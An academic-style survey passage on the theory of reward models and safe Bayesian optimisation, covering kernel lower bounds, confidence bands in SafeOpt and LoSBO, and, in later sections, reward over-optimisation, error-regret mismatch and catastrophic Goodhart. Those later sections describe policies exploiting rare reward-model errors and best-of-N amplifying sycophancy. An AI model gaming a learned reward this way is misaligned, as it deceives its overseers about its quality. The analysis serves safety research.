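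Lower bounds also exist for kernels that are not rotation-invariant. *Backward Feature Correction* (2020) gives one for targets that a network computes in L layers, each using the results of the one before. For L = 3 and d = 4,096, its formula requires about 12 billion examples for a kernel, whereas a deep network needs only polynomially many in d. Such a bound must cover a family of possible targets, because any single target is easy for some kernel. It can therefore show that a pretrained kernel learns some rewards slowly, but not that human preferences are among them.

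### A reward with one hidden direction

In the setting of Higuchi and colleagues, a vector x of d independent standard Gaussian numbers stands for a prompt with its answer. The true reward is g(u) with u = θ* · x, where θ* is an unknown direction of length 1 and g is a polynomial with an upper limit. This is called a single-index model. The learner observes numerical scores y, equal to the true reward plus bounded noise, so the data are not comparisons. The network has one hidden layer of m neurons:

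r̂(x) = (1/m) Σ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ).

Training has two stages. The first turns the directions wⱼ towards θ* while the output weights aⱼ stay at their random starting values. Each step uses one new example, weighted by e^(y/β₁) so that high-scoring examples count for more. The second stage freezes the directions, draws random biases bⱼ and fits the output weights by weighted ridge regression on new examples. The second stage is therefore a linear method applied to features learned in the first.

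At the start of the first stage, a random direction wⱼ in 4,096 dimensions typically has an overlap wⱼ · θ* of about 1/64. How fast the overlap grows depends on which Hermite polynomials g correlates with. These are u, u² − 1, u³ − 3u, u⁴ − 6u² + 3 and so on, and they are uncorrelated with one another when u is Gaussian. The *information exponent* of g is the lowest degree among those it correlates with. If this exponent is k, the initial pull towards θ* is proportional to the overlap to the power k − 1, which is a factor of about 1/64 for k = 2 and 1/262,144 for k = 4. The *generative exponent* is the lowest information exponent that can be obtained by first applying a function to the reward.

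The function g(u) = −u⁴ + 6u² − 3 peaks at 6 when u = ±√3. It is the fourth Hermite polynomial with its sign reversed, so its information exponent is 4. Squaring g lowers the exponent to 2, because g² correlates with u² − 1 (their product averages 192). No function of g has an exponent of 1, because g is even and so is every function of it.

With exponential weights, the update uses y · e^(y/β₁), which is approximately y + y²/β₁ when β₁ is large. The y² term gives a signal of about 192/β₁, whereas plain training gives none.

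Higuchi and colleagues prove that a constant fraction of the neurons come within ε of perfect overlap with θ*. Up to logarithms and a power of β₁, finding the direction takes about d^(p−1) examples (or d, if that is larger) and refining it takes about d/ε², where p is the generative exponent. In their setting p never exceeds 2, because the reward falls without limit as |u| grows, so a very low score means that |u| is large, which correlates with u² − 1. The total is therefore always of order d. For ε = 0.1 and d = 4,096, d/ε² is about 410,000. A rotation-invariant kernel would need on the order of 10¹⁴ examples for the reward above, assuming that Gaussian inputs behave like points on a sphere, which is nearly true in 4,096 dimensions.

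The theorem requires β₁ to exceed a threshold that does not depend on d, whereas earlier analyses needed β₁ to grow with the logarithm of d. Below this threshold, a few high-scoring examples could dominate before the network has found the direction. If β₁ is very large, the weights become nearly equal and the extra signal fades.

The mechanism depends on numerical scores, because squaring a label changes nothing if the label is a choice coded as 0 or 1. With comparisons, the curve of the logistic function might provide a similar signal, but the theorem doesn't cover that case. Ordinary reward-model training also updates all the layers together, reuses its data and does not weight examples by e^(y/β). Higuchi and colleagues describe the single-index model as a theoretical abstraction and suggest other input distributions and rewards with several hidden directions as future work.

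### From the learned direction to a policy

The final policy follows the exponential formula from the first section, π ∝ π_ref · exp(r̂/β₂), where β₂ is the temperature. Higuchi and colleagues compare this policy's average true reward with that of an ideal policy, computed from the true reward at a temperature β*. The difference has three parts, which come from the gap between the two temperatures, the cutoff of extreme inputs (where polynomials become huge), and errors in the learned reward.

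The first part is small and easy to calculate. Near a peak where the reward falls off quadratically, the exponential formula gives a normal distribution around the peak, and the average reward is about β/2 below the maximum. Using a temperature of 0.3 instead of the ideal policy's 0.1 therefore lowers the average reward by about 0.1. The cut-off adds at most a constant times β₂.

The third part is at most

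(2/β₂) · (largest reward in absolute value) · (coverage coefficient) · (root-mean-square error of r̂),

with the error measured after weighting inputs towards high rewards. To prove this, Higuchi and colleagues change the true reward into the learned one gradually. At each point along the way, the policy's average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the true reward and the error, divided by β₂. The division by β₂ reflects how the exponential formula treats mistakes. Overrating an answer by 0.2 multiplies its odds by 1.2 at a temperature of 1, by 7.4 at 0.1 and by 22,000 at 0.02.

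The error itself also grows as β₂ falls, because the second stage weights examples by e^(y/β₂) and so relies on fewer of them. For a quadratic peak, the bound on the third part is proportional to

β₂^(−1.75) · (1/m + ε) + β₂^(−1.375) · (nδ₀)^(−1/4),

where n is the number of examples in the second stage and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − 4δ₀. A temperature ten times lower multiplies the first term by 56 and the second by 24. Because of the fourth root, offsetting the increase in the second term takes about 316,000 times as many examples.

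With n = 100,000, a probability of 95% and β₂ = 0.1, the second term alone is 4.0, even if every other factor in the bound equals 1, so the bound is vacuous for rewards within ±1. Higuchi and colleagues suggest choosing β₂ from the temperatures at which the learning terms stay below some tolerance. In this example, ignoring the first term, the lowest such temperature for a tolerance of 0.5 is 0.45, and a hundred times as much data would lower it only to 0.20.

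The paper treats weighting by observed scores as an idealised benchmark. A more practical version takes the weights from a preliminary reward model but has a worse bound. Its sampling term scales as β₂^(−1−s/4), where s is the number of dimensions spanned by θ* and the neurons' directions. With s = 10, a tenfold drop in temperature multiplies this term by about 3,200 instead of 24. The true s could be much larger, since the recovery theorem aligns only a fraction of the neurons. More detailed knowledge of the preliminary model's peaks can make the term grow more slowly as the temperature falls.

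Higuchi and colleagues interpret this as a statistical mechanism behind reward over-optimisation, in which true quality falls as a policy earns higher scores from an imperfect reward model. The preliminary model's mistakes determine which answers the second fit concentrates on, and the low temperature then magnifies the remaining errors.

### Rewards that are smooth in some places and sharp in others

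Kernels also do worse than networks on some rewards with no single hidden direction, though the gap is sometimes much smaller. One example is a reward that barely changes across most answers but changes abruptly in a few places. Besov spaces are families of functions that allow this kind of uneven smoothness. Suzuki (2018), in *Adaptivity of deep ReLU network for learning*, proved that deep networks reach the best possible rate of learning in these spaces and outperform every linear estimator. Linear estimators, which include kernel ridge regression, predict with a weighted sum of the training labels, where the weights depend only on the inputs. According to *Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression* (2023), they do worse than deep networks when p, one of the space's indices, is below 2, the range that allows the sharpest local changes.

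The gap is known exactly in one dimension. *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) considers functions whose slope has limited total variation, so they can have a few sharp bends. The squared error falls like n^(−4/5) for a network with one hidden layer and like n^(−3/4) for the best linear estimator. If the constants were equal, 100,000 examples would give errors of 0.00010 and 0.00018, and the kernel would need 215,000 examples to match the network. The kernel's error falls more slowly because it smooths by the same amount everywhere. Enough smoothing to remove the noise from a flat stretch also blurs a sharp bend, and changing λ changes the smoothing in both places.

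Wavelet methods, which can smooth by different amounts in different places, also reach the faster rate, so the advantage comes from adapting to the data and is not unique to networks. The faster rate for networks assumes that training finds a global minimum of the penalised loss.

*Inference-time Alignment with Rewards in Besov Spaces* (ICML 2026) applies this theory to reward models that steer a language model while it generates answers. It proves that neural reward models outperform linear estimators when the true reward lies in a Besov space. It also analyses a procedure that alternates between sampling from the current policy and refitting the reward model on newly scored answers. Repeating these steps reduces regret, especially when the best answers lie in small, structured regions. Munos and colleagues also recommended refitting, but because the Bradley-Terry fit depends on the policy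 that wrote the answers.

In the worst-case comparison, each linear estimator learns at least one reward in the space slowly, whereas the bound of Ghorbani and colleagues applies to every reward without low-degree parts. Neither result establishes how smooth human preferences are or where they change abruptly.

### Rates for deep reward models trained on comparisons

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses comparisons and allows the Bradley-Terry model, among others. It bounds the regret of a policy that always picks the answer with the highest estimated reward. The proof first bounds the network's error in predicting choices by the sum of the error from finite data and the error of the best network of the given size. It then converts this into a bound on the error in the rewards, which requires that the comparisons connect all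 the answers. Finally, it converts the bound on reward error into a bound on regret.

The last step is more favourable when people have clear preferences. Luo and colleagues assume that the share of prompts on which the best answer beats another with a probability within t of 1/2 is at most a constant times t^(α/(1−α)). A larger α means fewer close calls, and α = 0 amounts to no assumption. If q measures the smoothness of the true reward, the regret falls like

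n^(−q/((d + 2q)(3 − 2α))),

up to logarithms. The table shows how many times more comparisons it takes to halve this expression when q = 2.

| Clarity of preferences | 10 input dimensions | 4,096 input dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 2.1 million | 10¹⁸⁵¹ |
| α = 0.5 | 16,000 | 10¹²³⁴ |
| α close to 1 | 128 | 10⁶¹⁷ |

Clear preferences greatly improve the rate in ten dimensions, but it remains slow in 4,096. The theorem does not use any low-dimensional structure, such as a single hidden direction, that could make the problem easier.

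It also prescribes the size of the network. For 4,096 dimensions, 100,000 comparisons and q = 2, the formulas give a width of 7 × 10¹³ and about 710,000 layers. The network must fit the data with the highest possible likelihood, and Luo and colleagues do not study whether training achieves this. The condition that the comparisons connect all the answers rules out most language tasks, because 100,000 comparisons can connect at most 100,001 answers.

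Their experiments used ten dimensions, two possible answers and 16,384 training comparisons. The formulas give a width of about a million and a depth of 48,000 layers, but the networks tested had widths from 4 to 4,096 and depths from 3 to 13. Regret first fell and then rose as the networks grew, as the theory predicts, and many different sizes came close to the minimum. In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues replaced a share of the choices with nearly random ones, and regret rose with that share. The experiments support the general account of what makes reward learning hard, but provide little evidence of the bound's accuracy for any particular network.

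### What a kernel bound implies about a network

An upper bound on the error of kernel regression also applies to a network only if the network computes nearly the same function. If it doesn't, its error may be above or below the bound. The experiments on fine-tuned language models support this similarity for some tasks and not for others.

The network of Higuchi and colleagues can do better than a rotation-invariant kernel on the reward −u⁴ + 6u² − 3. With a few million examples in 4,096 dimensions, the kernel cannot predict this reward better than a constant does, so any correct bound on its error must be large. With the same examples, the network may already have found the direction that determines u.

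A network that learns features can also do worse than the fixed kernel. In the earlier data, every better answer was both correct and confident. If the pretrained kernel instead represents correctness three times as strongly as confidence, its reward is 0.9t + 0.1c, which rightly prefers a hesitant correct answer to a confident wrong one. If training then strengthens the confidence feature until the two are equal, the reward becomes 0.5t + 0.5c and both answers score 0, although the kernel and the network both fit the training data perfectly.

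If a network learns a reward from far fewer examples than the lower bounds require for its starting kernel, it is not behaving like that kernel, and the kernel's certificate does not describe it. The certificate applies approximately when training is lazy, but the network then needs about as many examples as the kernel to learn these rewards.

The two-stage design suggests a partial solution. A developer could train the features on half of the comparisons, freeze them, and fit only the last layer on the other half. The frozen features do not depend on the second half, so the linear theorem of Zhu and colleagues applies to the last-layer fit. If the first stage had condensed the 4,096 features into ten, the theorem would bound the error in the reward gaps at about 0.15, for 50,000 comparisons and rewards within ±1. The bound was 1.9 with all 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons.

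But the theorem would still require the true reward to be exactly a weighted sum of those ten features. Higuchi and colleagues can bound the approximation error because they assume Gaussian inputs and one hidden direction. That error is unknown for features learned from human comparisons of real text.

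## Safe Bayesian optimisation and the unknown norm

Control engineers have used kernel error bounds as safety certificates for physical machines. They tune a controller by trying different settings on the machine itself, and a bad setting can send a car off the track or crash a robot. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 studies that tuned hardware with Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of past trials to choose the next one. Safe Bayesian optimisation also uses the model to rule out dangerous settings before anyone tries them. In theory, this works with high probability if B, the limit on the RKHS norm of the unknown function, is large enough, but engineers have no reliable way to find B.

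### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause introduced SafeOpt, the best-known safe method, in 2015. Let f(x) be the machine's performance with settings x. The engineer can measure this performance only with noise. A setting is safe if f(x) is at least a threshold h. The engineer supplies one or more settings known to be safe and a Lipschitz constant L, such that moving the settings by a distance d changes the performance by at most L · d. SafeOpt then repeats four steps.

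1. It fits a Gaussian process to the measurements. This is a probability distribution over functions, and it gives every setting a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). The mean is the kernel ridge regression estimate, and σ(x) is the earlier s(z) with an allowance for noise.
2. It draws a confidence band, μ(x) ± βσ(x), and keeps only the part that lies inside all the earlier bands.
3. It adds a new setting to the safe set if, for some setting x already in the set, the lower limit at x minus L times the distance between them is at least h.
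4. Within the safe set, it considers the settings that might be the best and those that might enlarge the set, and tries the one where the band is widest.

Some popular variants do without L and count a setting as safe when its own lower limit clears the threshold.

Safety depends on β. The function f is fixed, so the band must contain it at every setting and after every trial, with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds for

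β = B + (R/√λ) · √(log det(I + K/λ) + 2 log(1/δ)),

where R measures the strength of the noise and λ is the noise variance that the model assumes. Everything after B can be computed from the trials once R is known. It is also often small. In the main experiments of Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, B was 10 and the rest of the formula added at most about 1 over the 20 trials of a run.

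Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the model predicts 1.2 for a new setting, with σ = 0.3. With β = 2 the lower limit is 0.6, so the setting counts as safe. With β = 11 the lower limit is −2.1, and σ would have to fall below 0.064 before SafeOpt could accept the setting.

### Confidence bands set by hand

Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation they knew of replaced the theoretical β with a constant, such as 2, 3 or 4. The bounds available to early users were often so wide that they could stop exploration completely, but using a constant invalidates the guarantee. If f were a random draw from the Gaussian process, a band of two standard deviations would contain its value at a single setting about 95% of the time. SafeOpt's guarantee requires a band that holds everywhere for one fixed f.

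They tested β = 2 on 100 random functions of one variable, each with a norm of 10, and gave the model the correct kernel. For each function they generated 10,000 noisy datasets of 100 points. On average, the function left the band at one or more points for 2,727 of the 10,000 datasets. The standard deviation was 3,882, close to 4,453, the largest possible for that average, so the band must have nearly always held for some functions and nearly always failed for others. The data came from between 0 and 1, but the check covered −2 to 2, so some of these failures may have been far from any data.

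A function can leave the band without causing an unsafe trial, so they also ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions with a norm of 10. In the table, a final performance of 100% is the best possible and 0% is the safety threshold. The last row shows results for an alternative method, described below.

| Method | Runs with an unsafe trial | Same, for the worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
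|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, theoretical β with B = 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, theoretical β with B = 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, theoretical β with B = 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.9% |

With δ = 0.01, a valid band allows unsafe trials in at most 1% of runs on any function. With B = 2.5, the average rate across functions was below 1%, but the rate on the worst function was 13 times that limit. An engineer with one machine has only one function, so they can't rely on the average.

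Violations have also occurred on hardware, in a project that used safe Bayesian optimisation to tune one parameter of a race car. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) cites that project, but in the paper's own car simulations a SafeOpt variant had no violations. Confidence bands set by hand have worked in many applications, and Fiedler and colleagues conclude that algorithms that use them are cautious in practice but do not guarantee safety.

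### Why nobody can supply B

The table also shows why an engineer cannot just choose a very large B. Even the correct value stopped 30% of runs from exploring, and twice that value stopped 68%. In an example in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), a guess of five times the true norm left the algorithm with no setting it could try.

Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the RKHS norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into an upper bound. For many common kernels, the norm is a weighted sum over the function's frequencies, with more weight on higher ones. With the squared-exponential kernel, a wave of frequency ω contributes its size times e^(ω²ℓ²/4), up to a common factor, where ℓ is the kernel's length scale. Suppose f consists of a main wave with ωℓ = 2 and a ripple a thousandth of its size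 with ωℓ = 6. The ripple contributes three times as much to the norm as the main wave, so it makes the smallest valid B about three times as large, even though it would be lost in the measurement noise and would hardly affect the machine.

Measurements cannot give an upper bound on the norm of f either. The smallest-norm function that fits exact measurements of f has a norm no larger than f's, so it provides only a lower bound. A sharp feature between the measured points could make the true norm much larger.

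The norm also depends on the kernel. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) lists the norms of simple functions under three kernels of increasing smoothness. On the interval from −1 to 1, sin(2πx) has norms of 4.5, 21.2 and 64.7. The function |x|, which has a corner at zero, has a norm of 1.5 under the roughest kernel and an infinite norm under the other two. A value of B that is correct for one kernel can therefore be wrong for another. When Fiedler and colleagues gave SafeOpt a length scale four times too long but left B unchanged, at least 9% of the runs on the worst function included an unsafe trial.

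Many other uses of kernels avoid this problem. A proof that kernel regression eventually learns a function only requires the norm to be finite, and the algorithm never uses its value. SafeOpt requires the value before the first trial, and the engineer cannot find it by trial and error because a mistake may damage the machine. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that established engineering knowledge cannot at present provide a reliable bound on the norm. New theory still often assumes that such a bound is available. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) assumes a known norm, and *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) assumes a known bound on it.

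### Replacing the norm with a slope

Fiedler and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, Real-β-SafeOpt, computes β from the formula above instead of setting it by hand. The three table rows with a theoretical β show its results, and it had no unsafe runs when B was correct. Computing β this way restores the guarantee in theory, but the engineer still has to supply B.

Their other method, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation), does not use B for safety. It assumes that the engineer knows L and a limit E on the measurement noise. If a trial at x gives a measurement y, the true performance at x is at least y − E, and at another setting x′ it is at least

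y − E − L · (distance from x to x′).

LoSBO adds x′ to the safe set when this number is at least h. If the assumptions hold, every trial is safe with certainty, however bad the Gaussian process model is. LoSBO uses the model only to choose which safe setting to try next, so the engineer can adjust β freely. There is no proof that LoSBO will find the best setting, but it had the highest final performance in the table. The experimental conditions were favourable to LoSBO because the researchers calculated L from the true function and added 10%.

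Menn and colleagues extended the method to several safety constraints and used it to tune the steering controller of a test car. The car had to stay within 2 metres of its planned path and avoid turning too sharply after a simulated 1-metre disturbance. They chose L from simulations and expert knowledge. When tuning one parameter, scaled to run from 0 to 1, they set L = 4 for the path constraint. If the largest deviation on a lap is 0.8 metres, the margin is 1.2 metres. With the noise limit of 0.1 from their simulations, the next setting can differ from that lap's by up to (1.2 − 0.1)/4 = 0.275.

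In 15 trials, the method improved the car's tracking score by 70%. A further 13 trials with three parameters improved it by another 28%, and no trial broke a safety constraint. Communication faults gave the optimiser some false measurements. Menn and colleagues take the results as evidence that the method is robust, but a false measurement can exceed the noise limit, and then the proof no longer applies.

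Tokmak and colleagues object that L and the noise limit are usually unknown too, and that estimating L is about as difficult as estimating the norm. An engineer can at least judge whether a value of L is plausible, because L is a rate of change in physical units. For a steering setting, for example, an engineer can use a simulator to estimate roughly how many metres the path shifts when the setting changes.

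### Estimating the norm from data

The other approach keeps B but estimates it during the trials. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) generates random functions that match the measurements up to noise and vary freely elsewhere. The norms of these functions are known, and B is set to at least their average plus a margin for sampling error. In an example with a true norm of 1, this lower limit on B fell from 5.7 after 5 measurements to 3.0 after 20 and 1.7 after 50.

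This B is large enough with a chosen probability, provided that the true norm does not exceed the average norm of infinitely many such random functions. According to the paper, some functions violate this condition, especially those with a very large norm when there are few measurements. Early trials are therefore the riskiest. In one test, PACSBO and SafeOpt both started from the assumption that the function was smoother than it was. SafeOpt made an unsafe trial, whereas PACSBO corrected its estimate and stayed safe.

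The 2025 method of Tokmak and colleagues instead assumes that the true norm is like one more draw from the distribution of the random functions' norms. It generates 1,000 random functions, discards about 78 with the largest norms, and sets B to the largest remaining norm or a neural network's estimate, whichever is higher. With the paper's settings, the final theorem guarantees with 99% confidence that all trials are safe with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. This allows up to about an 11% chance of an unsafe trial, which is too high for a machine that must not fail.

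The method did better than that in tests. It underestimated the norm for only 2 of 200 random functions, although the researchers built those functions in much the same way as the ones used for the estimate. It also stayed safe on six simulated control tasks with up to eight parameters and in 30 trials on a real pendulum. On the simulated tasks, SafeOpt with a small guess for B often ran unsafe trials, and with a large guess it mostly explored too little or stopped early.

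The weak point is the assumption about the distribution, because a machine has one fixed f and nobody knows of a distribution that produced it. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that they in effect impose a prior on f, which is a probability distribution chosen in advance. The engineer no longer guesses B directly, but must choose how to generate the random functions. The data can then correct the resulting B to some extent.

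Wenzel and colleagues need no such distribution, but they require exact measurements that are safe to make anywhere. They fit the function on finer and finer grids and record how the norm of the fit grows. Their theory describes how this growth slows for sufficiently smooth functions, so they can extrapolate to the limit. In tests with up to 513 points in one dimension and 6,561 in two, most estimates were very accurate, although one supposed upper bound was slightly too low (4.49873 for a true norm of 4.49880). The theory is exact only in the limit, and they describe its use on finite data as partly heuristic.

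### What would limit the norm of human preference

For a reward model, the unknown function is r, the reward that reproduces people's choices. The theorems for linear rewards and very wide networks assume a bound on its norm. An engineer justifying a safety limit for a car has far more information to work from than anyone justifying a bound on the norm of r.

| What a certificate needs | Tuning a car's steering | Scoring answers |
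|---|---|---|
| Inputs | one to three parameters, within known ranges | any prompt and answer, described by thousands of features |
| Measurements | deviation from the path in metres | which of two answers a person chose |
| Limit on the noise | from the accuracy of the sensors | none for a single choice |
| Limit on the slope | from physics and simulation | no known source |
| Safety threshold | 2 metres from the path | only relative to another answer |

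We can't make a useful version of LoSBO here because we lack a slope limit, L. A steering engineer has physical reasons to expect gradual changes, but a single character can decide whether a proof or a program is correct. The two proofs with rewards of +1 and −1 and a similarity of 0.99 are only 0.14 apart, so L must be at least 14. If we knew that an answer had a reward of exactly 1 and set the threshold at 0, we could use this L to certify only answers whose similarity to it is above 0.9975. A pair with opposite rewards and a similarity of 0.9999 would raise the minimum for both L and B to 141.

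Even a single reward gap is hard to estimate accurately. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, about 1,500 people would still have to compare the same two answers to estimate a gap near zero to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Typical datasets contain only one comparison per pair. More comparisons improve the estimate but never give the strict bound on the noise that LoSBO requires.

The methods that estimate B are also hard to apply to reward models. PACSBO and its successor would need random reward functions whose norms are comparable to that of human preference. They build these functions from randomly placed copies of the kernel, and there is no evidence that preferences over text resemble them. The method of Wenzel and colleagues needs exact measurements on a dense grid. With 4,096 features, even two points per dimension would require about 10¹²³³ measurements.

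Simulation does not supply a bound on the norm of human preference, because a simulator of human judgement would be another model trained on human judgements, with errors of its own. A car simulator, by contrast, uses laws of motion that engineers have tested separately. Programs that check mathematics and code can evaluate a reward exactly, so a developer could at least compute lower bounds on that reward's norm, but those bounds would not limit the norm of human preference on other tasks.

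Developers of reward models have an advantage over control engineers because they can usually ask people to compare bad answers without causing much harm. They can therefore tune β before relying on it, for example by widening the band until it is consistent with people's choices on held-out comparisons. This replaces the unknown B with an empirical estimate that applies only to answers like those in the held-out data.

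## Low average error and a bad optimised policy

We may learn little about the optimised policy from a bound on the reward model's average error under the reference policy, even if the bound is true and tight, because the optimised policy can concentrate on the few answers where the error is large.

### One bad answer in 10,000

Suppose true rewards run from 0 to 1. Ordinary answers from the reference policy have true rewards spread evenly over this range, and the reward model scores them exactly right. But one in 10,000 of the policy's answers is a certain kind of bad answer, with a true reward of 0 and a score of 1.1. The average absolute error is 0.00011, and the reward model ranks 99.98% of random pairs correctly. A test set of 1,000 comparisons has an 82% chance of containing none of the bad answers.

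The bad answers score higher than all others, so best-of-N returns a bad answer whenever at least one of the N draws is bad. This happens with probability 1 − 0.9999^N.

| N | Chance of returning a bad answer | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.909 | 0.908 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.991 | 0.980 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.009 | 0.904 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.063 | 0.368 |

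The true reward peaks at about N = 100 and then falls, while the score keeps rising.

As with a single answer, best-of-N can make any set of answers at most N times as likely. It can return an answer from the set only if at least one of the N draws is in it, and if each draw is in the set with probability p, the chance of that is at most Np. This factor-N rule holds whatever the reward model does. In the example, the rule gives a limit of 10% at N = 1,000, and the true figure is 9.5%. To be sure that best-of-10,000 returns a certain kind of answer less than 1% of the time, without knowing how the reward model scores it, a developer would need the reference policy to produce it less than once in a million draws.

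The root-mean-square error therefore grows by at most a factor of √N. If the earlier linear bound of 0.15 for ten condensed features held for random pairs from the reference policy, the bound for a pair of one selected and one ordinary answer would be 0.15√N. With rewards within ±1, this bound becomes vacuous at N = 178, where it reaches 2.

The factor by which best-of-N changes an answer's probability depends only on the answer's rank. If no two answers have the same score and each is rare, this factor is about N · u^(N−1), where u is the share of reference answers that score no higher. For N = 100, it is 100 at the top, 37 at the 99th percentile and 0.6 at the 95th. Errors on the lowest-scoring 95% of answers therefore hardly matter for best-of-100, though an ordinary average gives those answers 95% of the weight. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses the same weighting to show that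 best-of-N makes an undesirable behaviour more common when it is over-represented among the highest-scoring answers.

### Error-regret mismatch

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025) use the term error-regret mismatch for cases where a reward model has low error on its training distribution but the policy that is optimal for it has high regret. They measure error as the average absolute difference between the learned and true rewards, divided by the range of the true reward, and scale regret from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. They call a data distribution safe, for an error level ε and a regret limit L, if every reward model with average error at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L.

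Their first theorem shows that a small enough average error guarantees low regret if the data distribution gives every possible answer some probability. Consider a single prompt. For the policy to choose an answer with regret L, the reward model's errors on that answer and on the best answer must add up to at least L. Each error counts towards the average in proportion to the answer's probability. If the average error is below L times the probability of the rarest answer, the policy therefore cannot choose an answer with regret L or more.

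The general condition also covers sequences of decisions and depends on the same minimum probability. Fluri and colleagues show that the condition is tight up to a factor of √2. In the earlier 20-token example, the rarest of the 10¹⁰⁰ possible answers has a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The required error is even smaller, so no developer could train or test a reward model to that accuracy.

The next result fixes the error level ε first. If some policy has regret of at least L, and all the answers it gives have a combined probability below ε in the data, then the data distribution is unsafe. The proof uses a reward model that equals the true reward except on those answers, which it gives the top score. Its average error is below ε, but the bad policy is optimal for it.

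Collecting different data may not help. If there are more than 1/ε such policies and no two share an answer, any data distribution must give at least one policy's answers a total probability below ε, because the probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Every data distribution is then unsafe. For ε = 0.01, 101 policies are enough. Fluri and colleagues suggest that these policies could each give harmful answers in a different style, such as in another language or with a cat emoji in place of every space.

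These worst-case results show that a misleading reward model with low error exists, not that training is likely to produce one. A network that has learned to penalise harmful answers in 20 languages may well penalise them in another. Fluri and colleagues leave open how closely the results match practice and describe them as weak evidence that current alignment techniques are not ready for high-stakes use. The results also assume unlimited optimisation. In the example with one bad answer in 10,000, a policy that always gives the highest-scoring answer has a regret of 1, but best-of-100 has a regret of 0.02.

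### What a KL penalty changes

Fluri and colleagues also prove a guarantee for training with a KL penalty. In principle, a small enough error ensures that the trained policy has lower regret than the reference policy, provided the data cover every answer and the reference policy is not already optimal for the penalised true objective. But for a fixed error level, they again find unsafe distributions.

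The exponential formula shows what the penalty does in the example. Let s be the score of the bad answers and β the weight on the KL penalty. For small β, the trained policy's odds of giving a bad answer are about

0.0001 · e^((s − 1)/β) / β.

With β = 0.1, the KL-regularised policy gives a bad answer 0.27% of the time when s = 1.1 and 96% of the time when s = 2. The KL penalty therefore protects against slight overrating of rare answers, but not against severe overrating. The ranking of answers is the same in both cases, so best-of-N, which uses only the ranking, behaves identically, and the share of correctly ranked pairs does not change.

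Making the bad answers rarer helps little. With β = 0.1, a score of 1.69 is enough for the policy to give them half the time. If they were 10,000 times rarer, the average error would be about 6,500 times smaller, but a score of 2.61 would be enough. Fluri and colleagues prove a similar result for the standard procedure, in which the reference policy supplies the answers for comparison and a KL penalty constrains training. The data are unsafe if, for every prompt, some answer has a low true reward and a small enough probability under the reference policy. Fluri and colleagues expect language models to meet this condition because these models put most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible answers.

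### Heavy-tailed errors

How much a policy can raise its average score at a given KL divergence from the reference policy depends on how often the reference policy gives answers with extreme scores. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. They prove that if scores under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, then for any target average score and any positive limit on KL divergence, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

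The proof moves a little probability to answers with very high scores. Suppose a new policy has a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving an answer that scores above a million, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. This raises the average score by about 10 or more. If the reference policy's scores exceed t with probability 1/t² (a heavy tail), the KL divergence between the two policies is only 0.00015. If they exceed t with probability e^(−t) (a light tail), it is about 10. As the threshold rises and the probability falls in proportion, the divergence approaches zero in the heavy-tailed case but stays at about 10 in the light-tailed case.

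A policy with a KL divergence near zero is almost the same as the reference policy, so its true quality is no better, provided that true quality is light-tailed. The penalised objective is very high even though optimisation has not improved true quality. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Training might instead find a different policy with a high penalised score. Capping the reward scores rules the problem out.

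Kwa and colleagues also prove a positive result. If the score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both are light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises expected true quality without limit. Independence is the demanding assumption, and they acknowledge that real reward models seem to violate it. In the example with one bad answer in 10,000, the error never exceeds 1.1, so its tail is as light as possible, but true quality still collapses because the error occurs only on bad answers.

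Kwa and colleagues tested which kind of tail real reward models have by scoring 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. The scores were approximately normal, which suggests a light tail, although a sample of this size would contain only one or two answers of a kind that occurs once in 10,000. They also searched directly for strings of tokens with high scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that gave this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama, and its average score would be only about 0.02 higher. Scores on random tokens were harder to classify. Kwa and colleagues conclude that these models are consistent with light-tailed errors but that future sources of reward may not be.

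### Over-optimisation in experiments

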